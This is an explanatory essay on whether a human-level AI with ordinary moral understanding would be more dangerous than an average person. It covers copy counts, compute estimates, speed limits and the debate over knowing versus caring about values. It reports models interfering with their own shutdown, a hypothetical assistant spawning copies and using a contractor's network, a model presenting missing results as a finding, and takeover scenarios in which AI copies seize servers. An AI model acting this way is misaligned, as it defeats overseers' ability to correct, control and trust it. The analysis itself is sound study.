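# Would a human-level AI with human-level moral understanding be more dangerous than an average person?

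## What is being compared with what

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does intellectual work about as well as a typical person. Most writing on the dangers of AI is about machines far smarter than any human, or machines whose goals are nothing like human goals. The milder case is a system that reasons and tells right from wrong about as well as an ordinary adult. Thoughtful people disagree about whether such a system would be more dangerous than an average person, less dangerous, or about the same.

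People who expect such a system to be more dangerous than an average person point out that it is software, so it can run faster than a brain and its owner can copy it. Those who expect less danger point out that billions of adults have roughly this much intelligence and moral sense, and nearly all of them go through life without seriously harming anyone. Both observations are correct. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because some people imagine a single assistant and others imagine a data centre full of them.

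An online essay, *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, asks why no human has ever taken over the world, and whether the same reasons would hold back a human-level AI. Many people don't want to take over the world. Ambition on that scale is exhausting, and failure could mean prison or death. Most people lack the skill or the starting resources, anyone can die in a car accident, and rivals take the opportunities that appear. Some of these obstacles would also apply to an AI. It would probably face competition from similar systems, and deleting a program's files is easier than killing a person, at least until the program has copied itself. Fatigue, however, has no obvious counterpart in software. The essay concludes that a human-level AI could be less or more dangerous than an individual human, depending heavily on the circumstances.

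But the AI in that essay has no human values and pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, as effectively as it can. If it had an ordinary adult's moral understanding, the first reason on the list, not wanting to, might apply again, though a person can understand that something is wrong and still want to do it.

### Knowing and caring

Moral understanding is the ability to tell right from wrong and explain why, about as well as an ordinary adult does. Moral motivation is caring enough about what is right to act on it. Someone who has both and shows them in how they act has moral competence.

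A driver backs out of a parking space late at night and dents the car behind. She knows she ought to leave a note, and she could explain that the other owner will otherwise pay for damage he didn't cause. But she looks around, sees nobody and drives home. There is nothing wrong with her moral understanding, and she would pass a written test of it, but her moral motivation fails that evening.

The gap between understanding morality and being motivated to follow it can be wide. An anthropologist can learn a religion's dietary laws well enough to settle arguments about them and still eat whatever she likes. An AI might understand all of human morality in the same way. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. For the purpose of stating the question, this report treats human-level moral understanding as leaving open what motivates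 the AI, so the description covers both an AI that would leave a note after hitting a parked car and one that would drive off.

### Capability, disposition and opportunity

Defence analysts have a standard formula for threats, which Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer. Singer wrote that the perception of a threat equals estimated capability times estimated intent, so reducing either one to zero removes the threat. He was thinking about disarmament, which reduces capability, but Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

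Later versions add a third factor. *Threat and SOF/Special Operations Response*, from the American military's Joint Special Operations University, tells analysts to weigh an adversary's intent, opportunity and capability. Psychologists use much the same three factors to explain behaviour of any kind. In the COM-B model, which *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* applies to medical ethics, a person does something only when she has the capability and opportunity to do it and is more motivated to do it than to do something else. The relative strength of her motivations matters for moral questions because she can have a mild wish to do right and still act on a stronger wish to get home.

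The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same scheme to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity.

Burglaries on a street show how the factors combine. The numbers below are invented. The expected number of burglaries a person commits in a year is the number of chances they have, times the share of chances they take, times the share of attempts that succeed.

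| Person | Chances per year | Share taken | Share that succeed | Expected burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest locksmith | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | all | 0.001 |
| Would-be burglar with no skill | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Skilled burglar in prison | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | all | 0.001 |
| Skilled burglar at large | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | all | 100 |

The locksmith could rob every house on the street but is no more of a threat than the man in prison, because a low score on any one factor is enough to keep a person nearly harmless.

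Multiplying the factors is only a way to keep track of them, because they affect one another. A capable agent makes its own opportunities, and a tempting opportunity can change what someone is inclined to do, as the empty car park did for the driver. Singer's formula also uses estimates, which can be wrong. People can look up an agent's permissions, but they have to infer its disposition from how it behaves.

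Opportunity varies more for an AI than for most people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into the importance of the systems the AI touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is authorised to take. A customer-service chatbot scores low on all three. The same model, with the same intelligence and values, would have the chance to set up new computing resources or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) elsewhere if it were deployed with access to cloud computing.

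The premise of a human-level AI with human-level moral understanding specifies how well the system reasons, but not how fast it reasons or how much reasoning it does at once. It settles only half of the system's disposition and leaves its opportunity to do harm entirely open. The AI will therefore seem less dangerous to someone who imagines it in an average person's position, with one job and one bank account, than to someone who imagines it holding the passwords to a hospital network.

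### One copy, one model, a population

A model is one trained AI system, and a copy is one running instance of it. Many copies of a model can run at the same time, but a person has no copies. The question of whether an AI is more dangerous than a person is therefore unclear until we specify whether "an AI" means one copy or all the copies of a model.

The law already faces a version of this problem. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2030 in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself and brings in several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The culprit could be one agent or any of eighteen, counting the original but not the other companies' systems.

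Arbel and colleagues argue that agents should be counted by their goals, and illustrate this with identical twins. Suppose Betty misbehaves, Anna always gets the blame, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and only a rule that treats the pair as one agent will deter them. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of an AI are one agent if they share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, but closer to a thousand agents if they run separate errands for separate users.

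It is uncertain which description fits real models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. Models that already interfered did so more often when the prompt warned that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend something like self-interest to their copies. The result is suggestive, but a warning about never running again also makes the prompt more alarming, and that alone might explain the increase.

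The number of AIs may not be the best measure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes how hard it is to pick out individuals among systems that people can clone, fork or move between machines, and offers the amount of computation as an alternative. This has some appeal for judging danger, because a copy that does ten hours of human-equivalent thinking in an hour of clock time gets through as much thinking as ten copies running at human speed.

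There are at least three possible comparisons: a single copy of the AI with a single person, a model and all its copies with a single person, or a population of copies with an equal population of people. People arguing about AI risk often switch between them.

Some easy arithmetic shows how far apart they can be. Assume that a copy and a person each have one chance in a thousand of doing serious harm in a given year. Copy against person is then a tie. A model with a thousand copies will do about one serious harm a year, which makes the model a thousand times as dangerous as one person, although nobody has assumed anything bad about it. Set those copies against a town of a thousand people and the expected number of harms is equal again. (The timing may still differ, since copies that share a flaw can all go wrong together.)

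If a model has many copies, comparing the whole model with one person therefore almost automatically makes the AI look more dangerous. Each comparison is still useful for a decision somebody has to make, even though this one can seem unfair, since a firm with a thousand employees is also more dangerous than one person and few people worry about that. A manager choosing between an AI and a new hire for one task needs to compare one copy with one person. A developer about to release a model is responsible for everything its copies will do. A government watching AI replace much of a workforce should compare the population of AIs with the population of people. An argument that settles one of these comparisons may not settle the others, so this report treats them separately from here on.

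### The average person

The human in this comparison is an average person, not the murderer or dictator people think of when they imagine a dangerous human. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the world had 5.8 homicide victims per 100,000 people in 2021. UN figures quoted by Human Progress put the rate at 5.1 in 2024. Even if every victim had a different killer, more than 99.99% of people killed nobody in either year.

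Lesser violence is more common but very unevenly spread. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) used national registers to follow nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, 3.9% of them had a conviction for a violent crime. The 1.0% of the group with three or more such convictions accounted for 63.2% of the total. A core of 2,812 people, about 0.1% of the group, averaged 16.5 convictions each and accounted for 19.8% of the total.

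Because convictions are so unevenly distributed, "average" can mean two things. The mean is about one conviction for every ten people, but the typical person has none. An AI with the character of the typical person would look safer than a randomly chosen Swede, because a random choice occasionally picks someone from the violent 1%. An AI with the character of someone in that 1% would look much worse.

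Convictions are a narrow measure of harm. The Swedish study left out sexual offences, and its registers didn't include crimes that never reached a court. Convictions are also a poor guide to harm done through high office, where one person's decisions can do more damage than many assaults. A bigger problem for optimists is that all these records come from people with ordinary opportunities. The typical Swede has no violent convictions, but he has also never commanded an army or had unrestricted access to a bank's computers. At least for the larger kinds of harm, his clean record could reflect a lack of opportunity as easily as a good disposition, and an AI might not lack the opportunity.

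### How real systems fit the premise

As of December 2026, no AI system matches human ability evenly across tasks, as the phrase "human-level" suggests. The leading models are far better than most people at some things. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-open problems in the field.

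AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average in October. The failures were odd. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. AI models also fall short on paid freelance work, but they are improving. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best model matched professional quality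 on 16.1% of projects in mid-2026, up from 2.5% eight months before.

All of these are professional standards, and most people would fail them too. A typical adult could not do an Epoch researcher's job or produce the architectural drawings that some of the freelance projects require. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* also compares AI with most human experts, and says Anthropic's newest model "almost" meets that standard. Compared with a typical person, the same model would pass on a wide range of computer work but still fail at some things a person would not. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what the user wanted. That weakness is also relevant to moral understanding, since a good part of treating people decently is working out what they want.

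"Human-level" is therefore a simplification, and it can mislead about danger in particular. The harm an agent can do depends on its skill at specific harmful tasks, and its average skill across all tasks is a poor guide to that. A system that writes dull reports but breaks into networks like an expert might be rated human-level overall, yet it could do as much harm as an expert hacker.

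## How speed and copying could add to a human-level AI's power

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any current mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

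A human-level AI is by definition not vastly smarter than a person, but its owner can pay to run it faster and in more copies without improving its judgement.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a mind that only speeds up, even a thousandfold, has not become more intelligent. A club chess player will play better with a month for every move than with five minutes, but we would not say she had become more talented. Her opponent sees only the moves, and people worried about a dangerous AI are in a similar position. It makes little difference to them whether a brilliant mind produced a good plan in an afternoon or an ordinary mind ran fast enough to fit a year's thinking into the same afternoon.

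Chalmers also describes how faster AIs might make themselves faster still, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips, and two years of their thinking doubles a chip's speed. The first doubling takes two years of actual time. The AIs then run on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the process. Manufacturing would slow it much sooner, since a chip takes months to make however fast its designer thinks. But the case for worrying about human-level AI can start from a fixed speed and a large number of copies, without assuming runaway speed.

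### Karnofsky's calculation

The best-known argument of this kind is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022, when he helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity because they could come to outnumber people and have more resources, whereas other writers had imagined a superintelligence that invents new kinds of weapons. He asks readers to picture a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying quickly, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

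He asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves it to other essays to explain why AIs would want to. His argument is therefore only about capability, and it applies equally to AIs with the kindest dispositions.

The AIs he describes are also much more capable than the typical adult. They can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer, and he thinks each might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader.

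The calculation depends on how developers make AI. Training a model happens once and takes enormously more computing than running a copy of it. When training ends, the developer still has access to all those computers and can run copies on them:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds run)

In his footnotes, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10^21 operations a year. The 10^30 operations used for training would therefore run about 320 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He regards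 this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times the computing Cotra expected anyone to have available by 2036, the year of his scenario. The formula is a ratio, so a tenfold change in either input changes the answer tenfold. Cotra's central figures for running a copy and for the computing available in 2036 would give about three million copies. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his, because they imply that such an AI arrives later and takes a larger training run.

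### The same calculation in 2026

No training run has yet reached 10^30 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If 10^26 replaces 10^30 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives about 32,000 copies. By September, Anthropic was already running more than 30,000 research and engineering agents at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

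The estimate of how much computation a copy needs also needs updating. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. It also estimates that people think at around 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. A copy that produces text at that speed would need roughly 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second. At a middle value of 2 trillion (2 × 10^12), 10^26 operations are enough to run about 1.6 million copies for a year.

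But the size of the training run is no longer a good guide to how many copies are possible. Karnofsky's developer had its huge stock of computers because of the training run. By 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, the hardware OpenAI used to serve users could do around 10^25 operations a day, or 10^26 in ten days. The total amount of hardware in service is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures this in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were probably running, or 12 million if installation takes longer than Epoch assumes.

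The OpenAI estimate assumed 480,000 H100-equivalents. Scaling it up to 16 million gives roughly 4 × 10^21 operations a second for the whole world.

| Computing available | Operations per second for each copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 operations over a year (Karnofsky) | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^26 operations over a year | 10^14 | 32,000 |
| 10^26 operations over a year | 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 million |
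| All AI chips in service, end of 2025 | 10^14 | about 40 million |
| All AI chips in service, end of 2025 | 2 × 10^12 | about 2 billion |

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reached a similar range by a different method. It modelled how fast Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could run a leading open model, and estimated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. At eight tokens a second each, that is enough for about 60 million to 2.4 billion copies. The low figure applies when every copy has to process a very long history, as an agent on a long project does.

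A copy that produces text as fast as a person thinks doesn't necessarily get as much done. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour, while the person's thinking would have amounted to only about 30,000 tokens. Epoch AI combined measures of thinking speed and tokens used per task to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Scaling it up to all the chips in service gives about 230 million. Karnofsky's "several hundred million" is therefore not an absurd number for the world as a whole, although he based it on a training run ten thousand times larger than those of 2026.

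Karnofsky's account of how the copies arrive has held up less well. In his scenario, one developer finishes training a human-level AI and has an enormous stock of idle computers to run it on. AI models have instead improved in steps, and the hardware they run on is busy. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing roughly tenfold, so a new model's copies mostly have to replace something that already earns money. Hundreds of millions of new workers would also be hard to employ within a year. Someone has to decide what they should do, and an invention still has to be tested, approved and manufactured before anyone can buy it. The number of copies can still grow despite these limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year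 since 2024. But gradual growth gives people more time to notice problems than Karnofsky's scenario does.

### Advantages that a head count leaves out

A full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 hours a year. An AI copy doesn't sleep and can work all 8,760 hours in a year, so 32,000 copies at human speed work as many hours as about 156,000 employees.

AI copies also need much less preparation than people. A human researcher needs twenty-odd years of education, then some months to learn how a particular laboratory works. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies can start with identical weights and an identical briefing, and can share code and experiment logs. If one copy spends a week learning how a company's accounts are organized, it can write up what it learned, and the next thousand copies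 can start from those notes.

In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, José Luis Ricón asks why a company like Google isn't far more efficient. He mostly attributes this to its employees being human. They need meetings because they can't read one another's minds, they forget things, and they resign. As the company grows, it needs layers of managers and may develop office politics and whistleblowers. Ricón imagines a Google where everyone is telepathic, remembers as much as they like and thinks a hundred times faster than normal. He believes such a company could threaten humanity's existence given enough time. Like Karnofsky, he assumes the system is hostile, and he deliberately rules out exotic inventions and superhuman persuasion.

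A model is also easy to back up because its weights are a file. If a copy stops running, its owner loses at most the work it had not saved, whereas most of what a skilled person knows is lost when she dies. Stopping one copy also leaves the others running, so a dangerous AI would lack one of the ordinary limits on dangerous people, who can do no more harm once they are dead or in prison.

Human conspiracies tend to fail because their members quarrel, lose their nerve or betray one another. Trammell expects that AI models will not be tempted to leave a laboratory and found a competitor, as human researchers often are. Udell (2022), in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, suggests that a colony of brain emulations (software copies of a particular person's brain) might be extraordinarily good at coordinating because they would have identical values. He guesses that even roughly human-level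 AIs could kill everyone if they took over their servers and ran enough fast copies. Copies of a real model might instead be loyal only to whoever is using them.

### Slow copies and scarce memory

A commenter on Udell's essay objected that a system equal to all of humanity, thinking fast and coordinating perfectly, is a superintelligence, not a human-level AI. The commenter is right by Bostrom's definitions, but this only affects what we call the system. Each copy would still have an ordinary mind, and the danger would come from the copies' speed and number.

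The same commenter argued more convincingly that nothing guarantees a human-level AI will run fast. The first ones might think fifty times more slowly than people, perhaps for decades, because somebody will pay to train one long before it can run at a decent speed. Ricón agrees that a very slow system would be no great threat, since plotting to take over the world would be of little use if each decision took a year.

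Today's models write quickly, but they don't always finish tasks faster than people. Epoch AI assumes that users will not accept less than 35 tokens a second, which is about four times the speed of human thought. But if a copy uses as many tokens as GPT-5 did, 100,000 to a million for a task that takes a person an hour, it would need between 48 minutes and eight hours at that speed. It would then work at about human speed at best. This is a low estimate, because it assumes the slowest speed users will accept, and newer models may need fewer tokens. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a much larger speed-up. It expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power, though those copies would be superintelligent rather than human-level.

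There is also a tradeoff between how fast each copy runs and how many copies the same chips can run. In Epoch AI's model, a rack of 72 chips reaches its highest total output with about 870 users, if the AI is working with a fairly short text for each one. Beyond that point, adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. Multiplying the fastest measured speed by the largest possible number of copies would therefore overstate what the chips can produce.

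Ricón himself objects that Karnofsky's AI copies would need too much memory. His example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that he says was trained on 1,024 chips. Those chips can perform enough operations to run about 125,000 copies. But GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes and each chip holds at most 32, so the 1,024 chips together can hold only about 90 sets of weights. He concludes that Karnofsky's population is far too large, even if better methods brought a hundredfold gain.

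The objection holds if every copy needs its own set of weights. In practice, many copies can share one set, as they do for the 870 users of Epoch's rack, and each copy needs separate memory only for its own conversation. When conversations are about three times as long, the number of users the rack can serve efficiently falls from 870 to 130. Memory therefore limits the number of copies, but much less than Ricón's figure of 90 suggests. Ricón doesn't think his correction makes anyone safer. He thinks one well-designed system with human-level intelligence, great speed and an excellent memory is dangerous enough that the number of copies doesn't matter.

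### Work that will not divide

A thousand copies of an AI can't always finish a job a thousand times sooner than one. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days. Ten of those days are spent waiting for deliveries and test results, and another ten on thinking that has to happen in order because each step depends on the one before. The other 80 days of work can be split among any number of workers.

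| Who does the project | Waiting | Thinking in order | Divisible work | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 | 10 | 0.08 | about 20 |
| One copy at 10 times human speed | 10 | 1 | 8 | 19 |
| 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed | 10 | 1 | 0.008 | about 11 |

One fast copy finishes the project slightly sooner than a thousand ordinary ones, because speed shortens all the thinking, while extra copies shorten only the part that can be divided among them. Neither shortens the waiting, so the project takes at least ten days however much computing is used.

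Trammell applies this kind of reasoning to research. Two factories can make twice as many chairs as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. Extra researchers help if someone can divide the problem into different useful pieces and combine the results, and only so many people or copies can be useful at any given time. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because the improvements have to go through several rounds of design and testing.

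One weakness of copies is that they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, and he still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But he argues that its timing depends on something economists have barely studied.

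Economists have a formula for this sort of bottleneck, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through it for research on AI software, which needs both researchers and computers for experiments. In a simple version that gives the two equal weight and measures both relative to today, the pace of progress is

(½ × researchers^−0.2 + ½ × computing power^−0.2)^−5

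With an unlimited number of researchers and no extra computers, the first term shrinks to zero and the pace levels off at 2^5, or 32 times today's. Forethought gives a ceiling of about 30. The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent, though. Changing −0.2 to −0.1 (and the outer −5 to −10) raises it to about a thousand, so the formula is better evidence that a ceiling may exist than of how high it is.

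Ricón accepts that an AI would often have to wait for the physical world. Nobody can work out how cells age by thinking alone, so an AI would have to run experiments to find out. But he notes that attacks on computers need no laboratory. Some other kinds of harm can also be divided almost perfectly among copies of an AI. For example, a million copies could each send a different fraudulent letter to a different person at the same time. The limits to parallel work therefore offer more protection against an AI that needs a scientific breakthrough than against one that only has to repeat a simple harmful act many times.

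### Average minds and a genius

A crowd of ordinary people may never think of something that one exceptional person sees at once. Ricón retells a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who as a student heard his lecturer, George Pólya, mention a theorem that nobody had proved. Five minutes later, von Neumann wrote a proof on the blackboard. Ricón says he doesn't know whether enough undergraduates, given enough time, could match whatever von Neumann could do, and nobody else seems to know either.

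If the answer is no, a human-level AI has a limit that more hardware can't remove. A million copies could check a million ideas, but only ideas that an ordinary mind can have. This seems a stronger objection to an AI with the abilities of a typical adult than to Karnofsky's version, whose copies have the skills of well-paid professionals. It is also stronger against some dangers than others, because an AI would need a genius only if its plan depended on an idea that nobody has had. Most of the harm that armies, governments and criminal gangs have done needed many people of ordinary ability and somebody to organise them.

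### Rivals and owners

No single model runs on all of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply. People would have billions of dollars' worth of other AI to help them if copies of one company's model turned against them.

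Karnofsky says that rival AIs keeping each other in check is a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. But he thinks the objection fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other, because the rivals would then be on the same side and only the total number of AIs would matter. That is a large assumption, and it follows from the hostility he assumed at the start. He gives no reason to expect one company's model to join a revolt by another's, and if some models would refuse, rivalry is a real protection.

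People also own the servers and can turn them off. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he argues that a large population of them would probably find some way to protect itself, perhaps with human help, and that by then AI might be so embedded in the economy that a shutdown would be very costly. This reply is the most speculative part of his argument. The many copies in his calculation run only because somebody pays for the electricity, so AIs that lost their owners' cooperation would at first lose most of their copies.

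Ricón adds that large models can run well only in large data centres, so good security at a handful of cloud companies would protect most of the computing power an AI could use. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on a draft, was less confident that the owners would notice if something took over part of their hardware. AI developers often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of what they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Either the developer or the cloud company could stop the copies if one of them realised that something was wrong.

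## Whether ordinary moral understanding keeps a powerful agent safe

Karnofsky's calculation counts copies that want to overthrow humanity. Most people don't want to do that, and an AI with their morals might not either. Ordinary adults have many chances to kill someone every day. They drive past pedestrians, cook for their families and look after other people's children, and hardly any ever use these chances to do harm. A hiker who meets a stranger on a cliff path could push him off, and the police would probably never find out. Such killings are so rare that few hikers worry about them.

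Billions of agents with human intelligence and human morals already exist, and they mostly live together in peace. If an AI matches them in both respects, we should expect it to behave about as well as they do. This argument relies on the record of how people behave rather than on a theory of how minds work, which is an advantage over most arguments about future AI. But the record supports the conclusion only if the AI cares about the morality it understands, morality is what keeps people harmless, and morality would also keep a far more powerful agent harmless.

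### Barnett on GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that machines had already come close to an average person's moral judgement. His evidence was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what its users meant rather than what they literally wrote.

Barnett was arguing with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had described a genie that grants your wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building by throwing her out of it. His colleague Nate Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett took such stories to mean that people would find it very hard to specify, in a form a machine could use, which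 outcomes are good. GPT-4 seemed to have made that much easier, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a verdict about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

Barnett cared that people could see these verdicts, because a machine might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answered when asked, so a developer could use its answers to grade another AI's behaviour. He also thought it unreasonable to demand moral judgement much better than a person's, since the wisher in the genie story already knew everything the wish left out.

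Barnett's claim was narrower than people often take it to be. He thought that getting an AI to adopt a specified goal was still unsolved and perhaps very hard. He did not say that alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue what people intend, was easy, that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI's researchers had expected AI to be incapable of understanding those values. He also did not think a human-level judge would be enough for a superintelligence, which might find and exploit small errors in the judge's idea of what is good.

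He also did not compare the danger from an AI with the danger from a person. He came closest when discussing how developers might use such a judge to train a human-level AI. He thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working if they could also make the AI adopt the goal they were training it towards. He expected millions of human-level AIs with good values to help greatly with the remaining problems. Karnofsky's huge population of copies would then be working for people's safety, but only if the copies had moral motivation as well as moral understanding.

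### Pope and Belrose on what an AI learns first

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a bolder argument in their essay *AI is easy to control*, also from 2023. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, partly because they think human values are simple. In a passage that *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* quotes, they argue that science can become ever more complicated because specialists divide it among themselves, whereas almost everyone in a society has to understand its values. Children also learn these values within a few years, so Pope and Belrose conclude that the values can't be very complex.

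If values are simple, an AI should learn them early, before it learns anything very dangerous. Pope stressed in a comment under one of the replies that he and Belrose expected an AI to easily adopt human values as a basis for its decisions, not just learn to predict what people approve of. An AI that grew steadily more capable would therefore be aligned before it could destroy civilisation by itself, and once moral, it would want to help people keep it moral.

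This argument has some merit, since a five-year-old knows that hitting is wrong long before she could do anyone much damage. But Pope's threshold is the ability to destroy civilisation single-handed, and an AI well below that threshold could still be much more dangerous than an average person. An AI could also become an expert hacker while its other abilities, including its moral ones, were still developing.

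*Some quick thoughts*, by an advocate of an AI moratorium, argues that a model's early values would probably not last. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights to improve its score on training tasks. As the model becomes more capable, new and cleverer machinery inside it takes over from the old. The new machinery could score well while pursuing any of a wide range of goals, and because gradient descent rewards the score, it does not particularly favor preserving the old machinery's values.

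Pope and Belrose would reply that gradient descent also removes waste. On their account, training would break up any circuitry a model was using to secretly plan murder and reuse it to improve the model's performance. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that people can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of other thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He suspects this is because brains adjust desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. If he is right, his example is more of a reason to worry about AI that learns as brains do than about language models.

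Byrnes objects more generally to drawing comfort from how well children turn out. Pope and Belrose described parents as shaping children into kind adults with crude tools, mainly rewards, punishments and role models, and found it striking how well this works. Byrnes thinks parents deserve little of the credit, because people are born with drives towards compassion and fitting in. To him, saying that parents make their children kind is almost as absurd as saying that parents give them four-chambered hearts. He guesses that these drives would fill a few hundred lines of computer code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

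A language model doesn't inherit these drives. Its developers train it on human writing and then reward it for answers that adult graders prefer, so it learns from the results of human moral development without going through it. It might still end up with much the same values, and Byrnes doesn't rule this out. For AI trained as language models are, he finds many of Pope and Belrose's hopeful claims plausible, but also many pessimistic claims. However, he expects the most powerful AI to learn differently, and he thinks their essay wouldn't apply to it in that case.

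### Knowing and not caring

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accuses Pope and Belrose of a very common mistake. He writes that nobody ever disputed that an AI will be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope replied that Soares had only skimmed their essay and had missed what it said about values becoming part of how an AI makes decisions. Pope may be right about the essay, but Soares's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it still applies to anyone who assumes an AI will behave well because it gives good answers.

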